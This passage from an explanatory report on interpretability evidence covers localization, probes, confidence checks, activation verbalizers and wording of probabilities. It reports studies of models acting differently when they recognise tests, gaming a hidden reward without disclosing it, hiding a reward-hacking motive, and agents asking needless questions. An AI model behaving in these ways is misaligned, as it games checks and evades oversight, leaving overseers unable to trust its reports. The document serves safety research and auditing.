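Tracing did not show where to edit, because facts with larger tracing effects at a layer were generally no easier to rewrite there. At layer 6, ROME's default, they were slightly harder to rewrite, with a correlation of −0.13. At most layers the correlation was close to zero. A statistical model based only on which layer the researchers had edited accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

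The 94.7 per cent figure is easy to misread because much of the variation probably comes from the last layer. ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. It is more striking that edits worked at almost every layer tested, including layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

Hase and colleagues kept looking for a connection between tracing results and editing success by varying the task and the editing method. They edited the model to forget a fact, state it more strongly, or produce it from a noisy prompt, and they tried four editing methods. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 per cent of the variation in editing success. It did best on the noisy prompts, a task of little practical use that they had designed to resemble tracing. It hardly helped even with forgetting, where one would expect a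 fact's location to matter.

They concluded that tracing and editing serve different purposes. Tracing shows where information travels on its way to the answer, while editing requires a place where that information can be overridden, and there may be many such places. The tracing results weren't wrong, but they didn't show that an edit had to be made at the locations they identified.

### What later studies found

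GPT-J is small and old by 2026 standards, and Hase and colleagues tested only short factual prompts. Their result has mostly held up, though knowing a location has helped in some cases.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) repeated the comparison on models that write by filling in blanks in any order instead of from left to right. The best layers to edit overlapped with the layers identified by tracing but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing them. *Moir* (2026), published a month later, still uses tracing to justify its choice of layers.

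Changing a model's behaviour by editing one location is little or no evidence that the behaviour resides there, though researchers often use such edits to support claims about location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) worked out the best possible edit for a given location and found that such edits at random locations could be as effective as retraining the whole model.

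Knowing where a model stores a fact can still be useful. Nobody knows where an ordinary model keeps a given fact, so in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted facts in known places. They trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented people's details, such as phone numbers and birthplaces, and let training on each group of people change only that group's assigned 5 per cent of the eligible parameters. They then ran the leading methods for making a model forget. These methods stopped the models from giving out the details but mostly missed the right parameters, and attackers could bring the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues supplied the true location, even a simple method erased the details and resisted the attacks. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports a success without planted facts. It combined tracing with other tests to choose layers in models that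 handle images as well as text, and found these layers important for making a model forget selected people. Current methods may therefore fail partly because they often find the wrong place. But ordinary training doesn't confine a fact to an assigned 5 per cent of a model, so there may not always be a right place to find.

The fullest recent test concerns a behaviour rather than a fact. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied AI agents that ask needless questions. For example, when told to ship the draft addressed to Sam, such an agent asks which draft the user means, even though there is only one. The researchers looked for models that made this mistake only some of the time, and found them in five of thirteen families. In each of the five, they found a direction at one layer and pushed the activations along it to make the agent act. This turned between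 72 and 100 per cent of the needless questions into actions, while pushes in random directions changed at most one case in 74. The result is a strong localization, although the random pushes were gentler, which makes the comparison less one-sided than it sounds.

Zavattari and colleagues then tried to correct the mistake permanently by retraining only the layers around that location, and compared this with retraining every layer on the same examples. In one model family, Qwen, the localized edit passed every test they had set in advance, while ordinary retraining made the agent skip too many questions it should have asked. In three other families, the localized edit failed and ordinary retraining did better. In the fifth, the outcome varied from run to run. The rule they had written down for predicting which models would suit the localized edit failed, as did its replacement.

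A leader who hears that researchers have found the source of a behaviour will probably assume they can now remove it. Whoever briefs her should say whether anyone has tried to, and on which model.

### Readable, sufficient and unique

A claim at the right level can still go further than the evidence. The most common mistake is to assume that a model uses any information a probe can read. Joshi and colleagues give the example of BERT, an early language model. A probe could identify parts of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97 per cent accuracy, and people concluded that BERT represents grammar. But when other researchers removed the information that such probes relied on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

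Zavattari and colleagues trained a second probe to read whether the agent's activations marked a request as ambiguous. In four of the five families, the activations marked the request as clear even when the agent then asked a needless question. In the two families where they ran the full experiment, changing this signal made almost no difference. Marking requests as even clearer removed at most one question in 74. Marking clear requests as ambiguous produced one new question in 25 attempts, though that sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. An engineer who saw the needless questions would naturally try to make the model better at recognizing ambiguity, but in most of these models that ability already worked. In the fifth family, Phi-4, the activations did show uncertainty, so improving that ability might be the right fix.

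A related mistake is to treat sufficient components as necessary ones. If patching a group of components produces a behaviour, that group is sufficient under the tested conditions. The model may still be able to produce the behaviour in other ways, even if those components are disabled. A laboratory that disables a circuit sufficient for deception and announces that the model can no longer deceive is assuming that the model has no other way to do so.

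Joshi and colleagues recommend testing a part of the model in both directions, by restoring it in a run that lacks it and by removing it from a run that has it. Even so, a model can partly compensate for a missing part, which researchers call self-repair. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) cites self-repair as a reason interventions don't give clean information.

Finding one circuit doesn't show that it is the only one. The circuit a search finds can depend on arbitrary choices, such as where the search started. In gemma, one of the model families Zavattari and colleagues studied, a small push along the direction they had found changed 9 of 76 needless questions into actions. An equally small push along another direction, which they had obtained by instructing the model always or never to ask, changed all 76. Had they tested only the first, they might have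 reported finding "the" direction for the decision and missed a much stronger one. In Qwen, the second direction did worse than the first. Writing "a direction" instead of "the direction" avoids implying that there is only one. The checks that come before any confidence rating address whether the evidence rules out rival explanations, or even a false positive.

### The case for tools that simply work

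A leader deciding whether to release a model may not care whether a tool rests on a mechanism, as long as it helps her decide. Some leading interpretability researchers would largely agree with her. In its post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now judged its work by success on practical tasks.

Its main example is Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero, while the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers steered the model against this recognition, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8 per cent. They only partly understood what was happening inside the model. The best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked at least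 as well as any direction from sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years developing.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that the field should judge its findings by the decisions they make possible. For policymakers, they say, depth of insight matters less than whether a method makes oversight feasible, for example by supporting a safety audit or offering a cheaper alternative to pausing deployment.

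Much of the objection is right. The steering result is evidence at the level of intervention, and it was enough to show that nobody should rely on the zero. A monitor can also work by reading information that the model does not use. Zavattari and colleagues built a tool that stepped in only when one probe indicated that the request was clear and the other indicated that the agent was about to ask. On Qwen, a simulated supervisor who checked some of the agent's work stepped in 65 to 72 times per 200 tasks without the tool and 0 to 9 times with it. Simply instructing the agent not to ask unnecessary questions made matters worse. One of the tool's two probes reads information that, as far as anyone can tell, plays no part in the agent's decision.

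Joshi and colleagues reply that a tool's success under one set of conditions doesn't guarantee success under another. They cite edits to a model that no longer hold when someone rephrases the question, steering that goes wrong on unfamiliar text, and probes that fail when the data changes. Someone deploying a model where safety is at stake needs to know when the tool will stop working, and good results on past tests can't establish that. Joshi and colleagues argue that a researcher who has stated the assumptions her tool depends on at least knows which ones to check.

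The pragmatists don't really deny this. Google DeepMind's team had expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to cope better with new kinds of data, but found that they mostly didn't. The team warns that a lie detector which catches only explicit admissions would score very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception, and it tells researchers to test on different data. It also says that a core difficulty in work like the Sonnet case is verifying a counterfactual claim, that the change in behaviour comes from removing the recognition of tests and isn't a side effect of steering. Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to show that a result holds across models and settings and that an intervention leaves unrelated behaviour alone.

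There is still no agreement on how to prepare for conditions that nobody can test yet, such as a more capable model or a user trying to defeat the monitor. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to work out in advance what would make a result carry over, but they admit that counterfactual guarantees are exceptionally difficult to obtain. A leader who waited for them might never release anything, or might release a model without a monitor that would have helped. It is probably sensible to require more explanation of why a tool works when its intended use differs more from the test conditions. A laboratory can use a tool that works without knowing why if it monitors its current model on the kind of work it tested and has people read what the monitor flags. It would need more explanation to tell a regulator that the same tool will protect its next model, because nobody has examined that model.

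Zavattari and colleagues' results suggest that an engineer who carried the setting over from one model to the next could easily push at a layer where it has no effect. All five of their model families had a layer where a push changed the decision, but it lay anywhere from 55 to 81 per cent of the way through the model. In Qwen, the push worked 97 per cent of the time at layer 28 and never at layer 20.

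## Checking a finding before rating confidence in it

A claim can be false even when the method is suited to testing it. A probe may succeed on a model that has learned nothing, and a patch may change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Six checks catch many of these mistakes, and some take little effort. Each should affect the confidence rating, which describes how good the evidence is.

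### Comparison with an untrained model

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. Testing 1,000 places at the usual 5 per cent threshold should produce about 50 apparent responses by chance alone.

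*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result in a language model. The researchers replaced BERT's learned parameters with random ones and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A probe could still tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones with some success. A random network can't understand a review, but it still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in favourable reviews. Other groups have found readable-looking autoencoder features and plausible circuits in random networks too.

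To check for this, a team runs the same analysis on the trained model and on *B* randomized copies of it, and compares the scores:

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained model) / (*B* + 1)

A small *p* means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 copies, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers tested three probes, comparing each trained model with 100 random copies. When they probed for sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. When they probed for parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the copies. The third probe read the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m, a small model. The numbers representing the words already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation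 in location before any layer had processed them. Random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent, while the trained model's final layers clearly did better than random ones. All three probes would have looked successful if compared only with guessing.

If a finding is no stronger in the trained model than in copies with random weights, any claim that the model learned the concept should be rated low confidence. A narrower claim may still hold. The probe still detects sentiment from BERT's activations, so a monitor that uses it could still work.

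The right comparison depends on the claim. Randomizing a single block of layers helps show whether that block contributes anything, and shuffling the labels shows how well a probe can score when there is no real pattern to learn. Many of these comparisons need no retraining, and some need only one extra run of the model, so limited compute is rarely a good reason for a laboratory to skip them.

*Dead Salmons* also proposes that researchers treat explanations as statistical estimates. A pollster who questions 1,000 voters reports a margin of error, because another 1,000 would have answered a little differently. A team that finds a circuit has also worked from a limited sample of prompts, and another sample might have led it to another circuit. Under the proposal, the team first states which questions about the model its explanation must answer, what forms of explanation it will consider, and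 how it will score errors. The best explanation *e* is then the one with the lowest average error:

*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(the model's actual answer to *q*, the answer *e* predicts)

Here *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. If *L* is high even for the best candidate explanation, none of the candidates fits the model well. If several candidates tie, the team should report all of them. It should also repeat the analysis with resampled prompts and different random starting points, and report how much the result varies.

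The proposal exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. It still covers work by pragmatists, who judge a tool by whether it works, because a test of usefulness can also give a false positive that goes unnoticed if nobody runs the test on a random model. That seems right, although few teams are likely to adopt the full scheme soon. A briefing writer can at least ask what the team compared its result with.

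### A second, independent method

A second method adds confidence only if it could have contradicted the first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's earlier research. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A graph of the model's features suggested that the model first arrived at Texas and then at Austin. The graph came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model, so it might have been wrong about the model. The researchers then replaced the Texas feature in the real model with a California feature, and the model answered Sacramento. If the graph had been wrong, the answer would probably have stayed the same or turned into nonsense.

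Evidence from outside the model can be better still. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a tool that describes activations in English, and its descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. They therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. An error in the tool could not have put those examples in the training data.

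Agreement between two methods should raise the confidence rating if they have different weaknesses. It counts for less if they share one, such as reliance on the same autoencoder or the same AI judge. Disagreement should lower the rating, but only once someone has confirmed that the second method could detect the effect. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a method seemed unable to. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When asked whether a model was being sycophantic, one oracle was right only 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. But it tended to answer "No" to everything. When Bauer and colleagues measured how strongly it leaned towards "Yes" in each case, a sycophantic case scored higher than a non-sycophantic one 83 per cent of the time.

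### New prompts and conditions

Researchers often find an effect on the prompts they used to look for it, so they need to test it on other prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while a hidden instruction hinted that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers steered its activations so that the reward became a penalty, it gave odd numbers more often. Random steering had a weaker effect.

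This is respectable evidence from an intervention, but the behaviour was fragile. The researchers reported that changing the size of the reward changed how often the model cheated, and that the experiment did not appear to replicate on the version of the model that Anthropic offers to outside developers. A leader could fairly conclude that Opus 4.6 represented the reward in this set-up, but not that it generally does so when it games a task.

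A finding that something is absent needs this check even more. In another experiment, Anthropic's team trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide this. The tool for describing activations detected the motive when applied just before the middle of the model, but not two-thirds of the way through. Someone who had tried only the later layer might have reported that the model had no hidden motive.

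A finding deserves more confidence if it holds on new prompts of the same kind as the original ones, and still more if it holds under conditions close to the intended use. If it fails on some prompts, the writer should limit the claim to the prompts where it holds, or lower the rating.

### Sufficiency and necessity

*Dead Salmons* includes an example in which either of two pathways is enough to produce a behaviour. In a simple version, a model refuses a request if component A or component B detects a weapon, and both normally do. One team switches off everything except A, sees that the model still refuses, and concludes that A is the refusal circuit. Another team does the same with B. Both tests are sound, but each team is wrong to call its component the refusal circuit, because the other component is also enough to produce a refusal.

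The two circuits are equally small, so preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, but removing one component at a time does. If A alone were the circuit, removing it would stop the refusals, but the model still refuses because of B. The model stops refusing only when the researchers remove both components.

A claim that a component causes a behaviour should rest on tests in both directions. A result in one direction can still justify moderate confidence if the claim covers only what was tested.

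### Rival explanations

An intervention may succeed for an unexpected reason. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024), Makelov and colleagues patched a direction that seemed to correspond to a known feature, and the model's behaviour changed as expected. But Lin and Liu (2026) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that activating a direction at right angles to the first produced the same change. The effect therefore didn't show that the behaviour depended on the first direction.

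An invented example with two activations shows how a patch can mislead. The first activation is 1 on French text and 0 on English text, but nothing later in the model uses it. Raising the second would switch the output to French, but it stays at 0 on all ordinary text because the model chooses its language elsewhere. The activations are therefore (1, 0) on French text and (0, 0) on English text.

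A researcher patches the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, from the French run into the English one. The French run's component along this direction is 1/√2, so the English run becomes

(0, 0) + (1/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (½, ½)

The second number has risen, so the model starts writing French. The researcher concludes that this direction carries the model's choice of language, although neither number affects that choice in normal use. Patching the numbers separately would reveal the mistake. The first has no effect on the output and the second is 0 in both runs, so neither patch would change what the model writes.

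The features a team finds can also depend on the size of its autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and inserted features from a larger one into a smaller one. About a third of the larger autoencoder's features were missing from the smaller one. They also found that features from larger autoencoders could break down into combinations of features from smaller ones. So a team that reports a "deception" feature might have found two narrower features, or none, if it had used an autoencoder of a different size.

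The feature can still be useful, since the larger autoencoder may have captured something real that the smaller one missed. The team should check whether a similar feature appears when it trains another autoencoder. If it doesn't, the team can describe what this feature does, but it should have low confidence that the feature is a basic unit of the model's thinking. It should be especially cautious about reporting that no deception feature was active, because its autoencoder may not contain one.

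Every causal claim rests on assumptions that rule out rival explanations of this kind. Lin and Liu audited ten papers from four branches of the field to see whether researchers state these assumptions. None of the papers had a section setting them out, though six discussed them in part. None included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false. Five treated a success measure, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as if it established the cause, and three more partly did so.

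In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. Again they found no dedicated section on assumptions, and they judged that between 19 and 26 papers substituted a success measure for an argument about causes, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But the coders read only the titles, abstracts and basic details. An abstract can't contain such a section, so finding none in 30 is very weak evidence about the full papers. The smaller audit is better evidence on this point, although it had only one coder and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately.

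The two coders also often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa, where 1 is again perfect agreement, was 0.56 on what kind of claim an abstract made, 0.52 on whether it described a test that could fail, 0.43 on whether it substituted a success measure, and only 0.26 on whether it disclosed assumptions. When another person later recoded the 30 papers, agreement with the earlier result on disclosure was 0.08. Lin and Liu argue that this low agreement strengthens their case, since clear disclosures would be easy to recognize. Disagreement this large also makes their exact counts too unreliable to quote.

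They propose that every paper should do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether it claims a cause or an association.
2. Name the reasoning that lets the experiment establish a cause, if it claims one.
3. List its assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a result that would count against it.
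5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu concede that such sections could turn into boilerplate, but they would still help a briefing writer see which rival explanations the team had considered. If a paper names none, she can ask the researchers for the most likely other explanation and how they ruled it out. If they have no answer, the finding shouldn't get more than low confidence as an account of causes.

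### The final model

Labs study their models throughout training, so a finding in a system card may be about a version that no customer will use. For instance, the replies in Russian came from early versions of Opus 4.6. Later training can remove a behaviour, or keep it but change how the model produces it.

Some evidence suggests that tools still work after modest changes to a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, reused a tool on lightly retrained versions of the model it was built for, and found that its performance dropped noticeably only for the largest model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder test, in which researchers retrained four models to conceal a word such as "moon". A tool built for the original models named the word at 14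 to 27 per cent of positions in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw their tools transfer well between model versions, but say they did not study this carefully.

These results show that a tool may still work after retraining, but they don't show that an earlier finding still holds. To check that, the team has to rerun the experiment on the final model, which should take fairly little work because the prompts and code already exist. Until then, confidence that a finding applies to the released model should be moderate at most if it came from a nearly finished version, and low if it came from an early one.

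### Tools that describe activations in English

Several of these examples use *activation verbalizers*, language models that take another model's activations and describe them in words. They pose a special risk because their output already reads like an explanation. Someone has to work out what a probe's score means before reporting it, but a verbalizer's sentence can go straight into a briefing without that step.

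The most prominent kind is the *natural language autoencoder*, which Anthropic has used to examine its models before release. It consists of two language models. One turns an activation **a** into a few short passages of English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, giving **â**. Training rewards the pair for making **â** close to **a**. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

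FVE = 1 − (average of ‖**a** − **â**‖²) / (average of ‖**a** − **ā**‖²)

where **ā** is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Anthropic's autoencoders score between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't measure whether the text is true. Šekrst and Geld imagine a text that describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model's decision to soften bad news. The second model may need only those words to rebuild the activation, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score.

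A 2026 Alignment Forum post, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, describes a direct test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. An autoencoder of this kind first learns from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking as it reads a passage. The experimenters trained one autoencoder on normal guesses and another on guesses they had told Claude to make false. The first reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.70 and the second 0.68, although 99.3 per cent of the second one's claims about the passages were wrong. The descriptions usually quoted the last word correctly, which may have been enough to produce a high FVE. Even the normal autoencoder was right only 7.6 per cent of the time, down from 21 per cent before the main stage of training.

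Anthropic's own autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran it on passages of ordinary text and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract its claims and check them against the passage. According to the Alignment Forum post, claims about the general theme were right 64 per cent of the time, claims about particular people or things 28 per cent, and claims about details 24 per cent. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

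All these figures concern what the text contained, which anyone can look up. They don't cover claims about what the model believed or intended, which are the claims a policymaker would care about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of one such belief, evaluation awareness, which is the model's belief that it is being tested. They compared tests with real use, steered the model towards and away from awareness, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. The autoencoder's readings moved as expected each time. Šekrst and Geld reply that the readings would have moved the same way if the activations reflected only that a prompt looked artificial, with no belief about being tested. The experiments do show that the autoencoder picks up something related to testing.

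The percentages are harder to defend. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement, reports signs that the model suspected it was being tested on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any one token suggested awareness. Suppose that a description wrongly suggests awareness once in 1,000 times, and that these errors are independent. Then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent, of transcripts would count as aware even if the model never suspected a test. With 100 tokens, about 10 per cent would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and advise using the readings only to compare conditions. A briefing could say that awareness seems more common in tests than in real use,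 but not that the model suspects a test 26 per cent of the time.

A verbalizer may also extract nothing from the activations beyond the text the model was reading. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two older methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. The better method averaged 64 per cent with one model and 61 per cent with another. The same models, given only the text and the question, averaged 64 and 68 per cent. Further experiments showed that the answers often came from information already stored in the verbalizer.

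Newer results are more favourable. In the secret-word test, three versions of a model read identical text and the verbalizer gave a different answer for each, so the text alone can't account for the answers. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's native language, a book's period and a blogger's age. Under almost every wording of the question, the model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the original text.

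Descriptions may be least useful for questions about why a model did something. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether it had caused the mistake, then tested whether the natural language autoencoder's description revealed that cause. After an early stage, neither longer training nor a better design improved the results. They also cite a study in which several tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

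One simple precaution is to check whether a claim recurs across neighbouring tokens, because recurring claims are more likely to be true. Bauer and colleagues asked an activation oracle for a secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of the cases passed. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding true ones briefly at the end of training; rewarding them throughout had made the descriptions vague. These precautions don't replace checking with a second method, because a verbalizer can make the same mistake on every attempt.

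Verbalizers are still good at suggesting what to investigate. In Anthropic's hidden-motive experiment, an AI auditor without access to the training data found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it had an autoencoder, and in less than 3 per cent with other tools. Anthropic says it reads the descriptions for themes and tries to confirm those themes by other methods before fully trusting them. Šekrst and Geld object that for hidden motives in a real model there may be no other method. If so, confidence should stay low even when the description is fluent.

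Public descriptions of the method haven't encouraged this caution. Anthropic's announcement said it turns Claude's thoughts into text, and Šekrst and Geld found news reports that repeated this. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator would treat a description as testimony, or the lack of one as proof of innocence.

### From checks to a rating

The table below is a proposal for turning the checks into a rating. No laboratory or standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether it leads to better judgments. A finding gets the lowest rating it earns in any row, because a single failed check can mean the finding is wrong. The row on sufficiency and necessity applies only to causal claims.

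A writer can often justify a higher confidence rating by making a narrower claim. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases, Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculator's answer of 492 and reported the correct answer, 491. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and a second method supported this. If the finding passed the other checks, a writer could express moderate confidence that Opus 4.6 relied on its own earlier answer in this transcript. The broader claim that it generally ignores tools that contradict it would warrant low confidence, because the evidence comes from a single case.

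| Check | Low confidence | Moderate confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an untrained or shuffled model | No comparison, or no clear difference | Clearly better than one suitable comparison | Clearly better than several, with the uncertainty reported |
| Second, independent method | None, or only repeated samples from one verbalizer | One method with different weaknesses agrees | Agreement includes an intervention or outside evidence, such as training data |
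| New prompts and conditions | Only the prompts that produced the finding | Fresh prompts of the same kind | Conditions close to the intended use |
| Sufficiency and necessity | Neither tested | One tested, and the wording goes no further | Both tested, including a search for backup pathways |
| Rival explanations | None named | The most likely rival tested and ruled out | All serious rivals named, tested and ruled out |
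| Final model | Early version only | Nearly finished version | Repeated on the released model |

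## Expressing likelihood in words and numbers

A leader needs a confidence rating for each finding and also the likelihood of whatever she is relying on, such as the probability that a monitor will still work on the released model. Intelligence agencies have struggled to express likelihood since the 1950s because readers often infer a different probability than the writer intended.

### Statements with an outcome

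A forecaster can give a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow because by midnight it will either have rained or not. The claim "this feature represents deception" has no such outcome. Two teams could agree about the result of every experiment on the feature and still disagree about the claim, because they use "represents" differently. Nobody could therefore discover that a 70 per cent probability for the claim was too high.

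The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), which sets out how British analysts word their judgments, attaches probability to statements and to past, present or future events. In their RAND report *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence*, Brown and Shuford (1973) wrote that one advantage of numbers is that they focus attention on "confirmable events", which someone who knew all the facts could definitely judge true or false. Asking a researcher for a number is therefore a good way to find out whether she has made a definite claim.

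An interpretability team can usually replace a claim that has no outcome with one that does. The figures below are invented.

| Claim with no clear outcome | Statement that someone can check |
|---|---|
| "This feature represents deception" | On 500 new transcripts, the feature will fire on at least 80 per cent of those that reviewers judge deceptive and at most 10 per cent of the rest |
| "This feature controls deception" | Suppressing this feature will lower the rate of deceptive answers on new prompts by at least a quarter |
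| "This feature is a basic unit of the model's thinking" | A second autoencoder, trained separately, will contain a feature that fires on mostly the same texts |
| "The model has no hidden motive" | An auditor with these tools and 40 hours will find no hidden motive that a second method confirms |

The last replacement is much weaker than the original claim because an auditor might miss a motive that exists, so a leader should know that the probability she hears is about the audit's result.

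Predictions also need thresholds. If a team predicts only that suppressing the feature will "lower" the rate, a drop from 10 to 9.9 per cent would count as a success. The team should also name the model version and say who will judge the answers.

Splitting a claim into separate statements shows which ones are less certain. A researcher might give the first statement in the table a 90 per cent probability because her feature has fired reliably so far, and the second only 40 per cent because she has never tried an intervention. If she had written only that the feature "represents deception", a reader could not tell that she was less sure of the second statement.

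Readers can easily confuse probabilities with rates. "The feature fires on 90 per cent of deceptive transcripts" is a rate, while "there is a 90 per cent chance that the feature will work on the released model" is a judgment about a single event. Writing rates as counts, such as "90 of the 100 deceptive transcripts", makes the confusion less likely.

### "A serious possibility"

In a March 1951 estimate, the US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds they had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

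Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the text what probability they had meant. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) reports that one had meant about 20 per cent, another 80 per cent, and the rest something in between. They had all approved the same sentence but understood it differently. A laboratory's safety committee could easily do the same if it signed off on "a real possibility" that a model conceals its motives.

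Kent illustrated the problem with the example of an officer describing an aerial photograph. When the officer reports a runway 10,000 feet long, he is stating a fact. When he adds that the airfield is "almost certainly" military, he is judging something others know but he doesn't. When he says its owners will "probably" lengthen the runway, he is judging something they may not have decided yet. An interpretability briefing can likewise report a probe's measured accuracy, judge whether the model uses the information the probe detects, and predict whether the next model will do the same. Only the accuracy is a fact, so the writer should give a probability for each of the other two.

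Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meanings of the words. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but found the distinctions finer than their evidence could justify. They then started again from the numbers and kept five levels: "almost certain" (about 93 per cent), "probable" (75), "chances about even" (50), "probably not" (30) and "almost certainly not" (7).

Kent and his colleagues reserved "possible" for matters on which nobody could give odds, and they banned adjectives such as "serious" or "distinct" in front of it. Kent pointed out that any horse in a ten-horse race can possibly win, even one with three legs. The rule suits some claims about AI models well. If no existing tool could detect a certain kind of hidden motive, a team can say that such a motive is possible and that it can't estimate the odds. Calling the motive "a distinct possibility" would imply an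 estimate that the team doesn't have.

Kent's opponents, whom he called "poets", thought a writer could convey only a general sense of the odds, and they liked phrases such as "may well". Kent gave up on printing his chart in every estimate.

People disagree about what some common expressions of likelihood mean. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey in which 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers gave the odds they associated with various expressions. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70 per cent of people came within 10 points of the most common answer. Among the analysts, 16 of 41 expressions met this standard, including "almost certainly", "probably", "likely" and "unlikely". "Serious possibility" did not, with only 49 per cent of analysts near the most common answer. The policy officers tended to assign lower probabilities than the analysts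 did, so the people meant to act on the estimates read them as weaker than the writers intended.

The survey was informal and is now more than sixty years old, but two of the expressions that analysts interpreted inconsistently are common in interpretability writing. Only 58 per cent of analysts gave an answer near the most common one for "suggests", and 51 per cent did for "indicates that". When Anthropic's June summary reported that its analyses "indicate" that Mythos 5 is aware of its transgressions, some readers could have taken the claim as nearly certain and others as only slightly more likely than not.

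### The Pentagon's trial of percentages

In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, began printing percentages beside judgments in some of its reports. General Samuel Wilson, who became its director that May, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could too. Senior Pentagon officials had also complained about phrases like "it is believed". *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reports that the analysts added a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources.

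At the end of the trial, the agency surveyed 750 readers and received 128 replies. Most respondents liked the percentages and said these made them more confident in the agency's judgments. This is limited evidence for the percentages, because enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply, and greater confidence is only good if the judgments deserve it. The letters drew little enthusiasm, so the agency dropped them. In July it extended the percentages to all major judgments in one of its main series of reports. It kept them until at least August 1977, and probably in some form for another two years.

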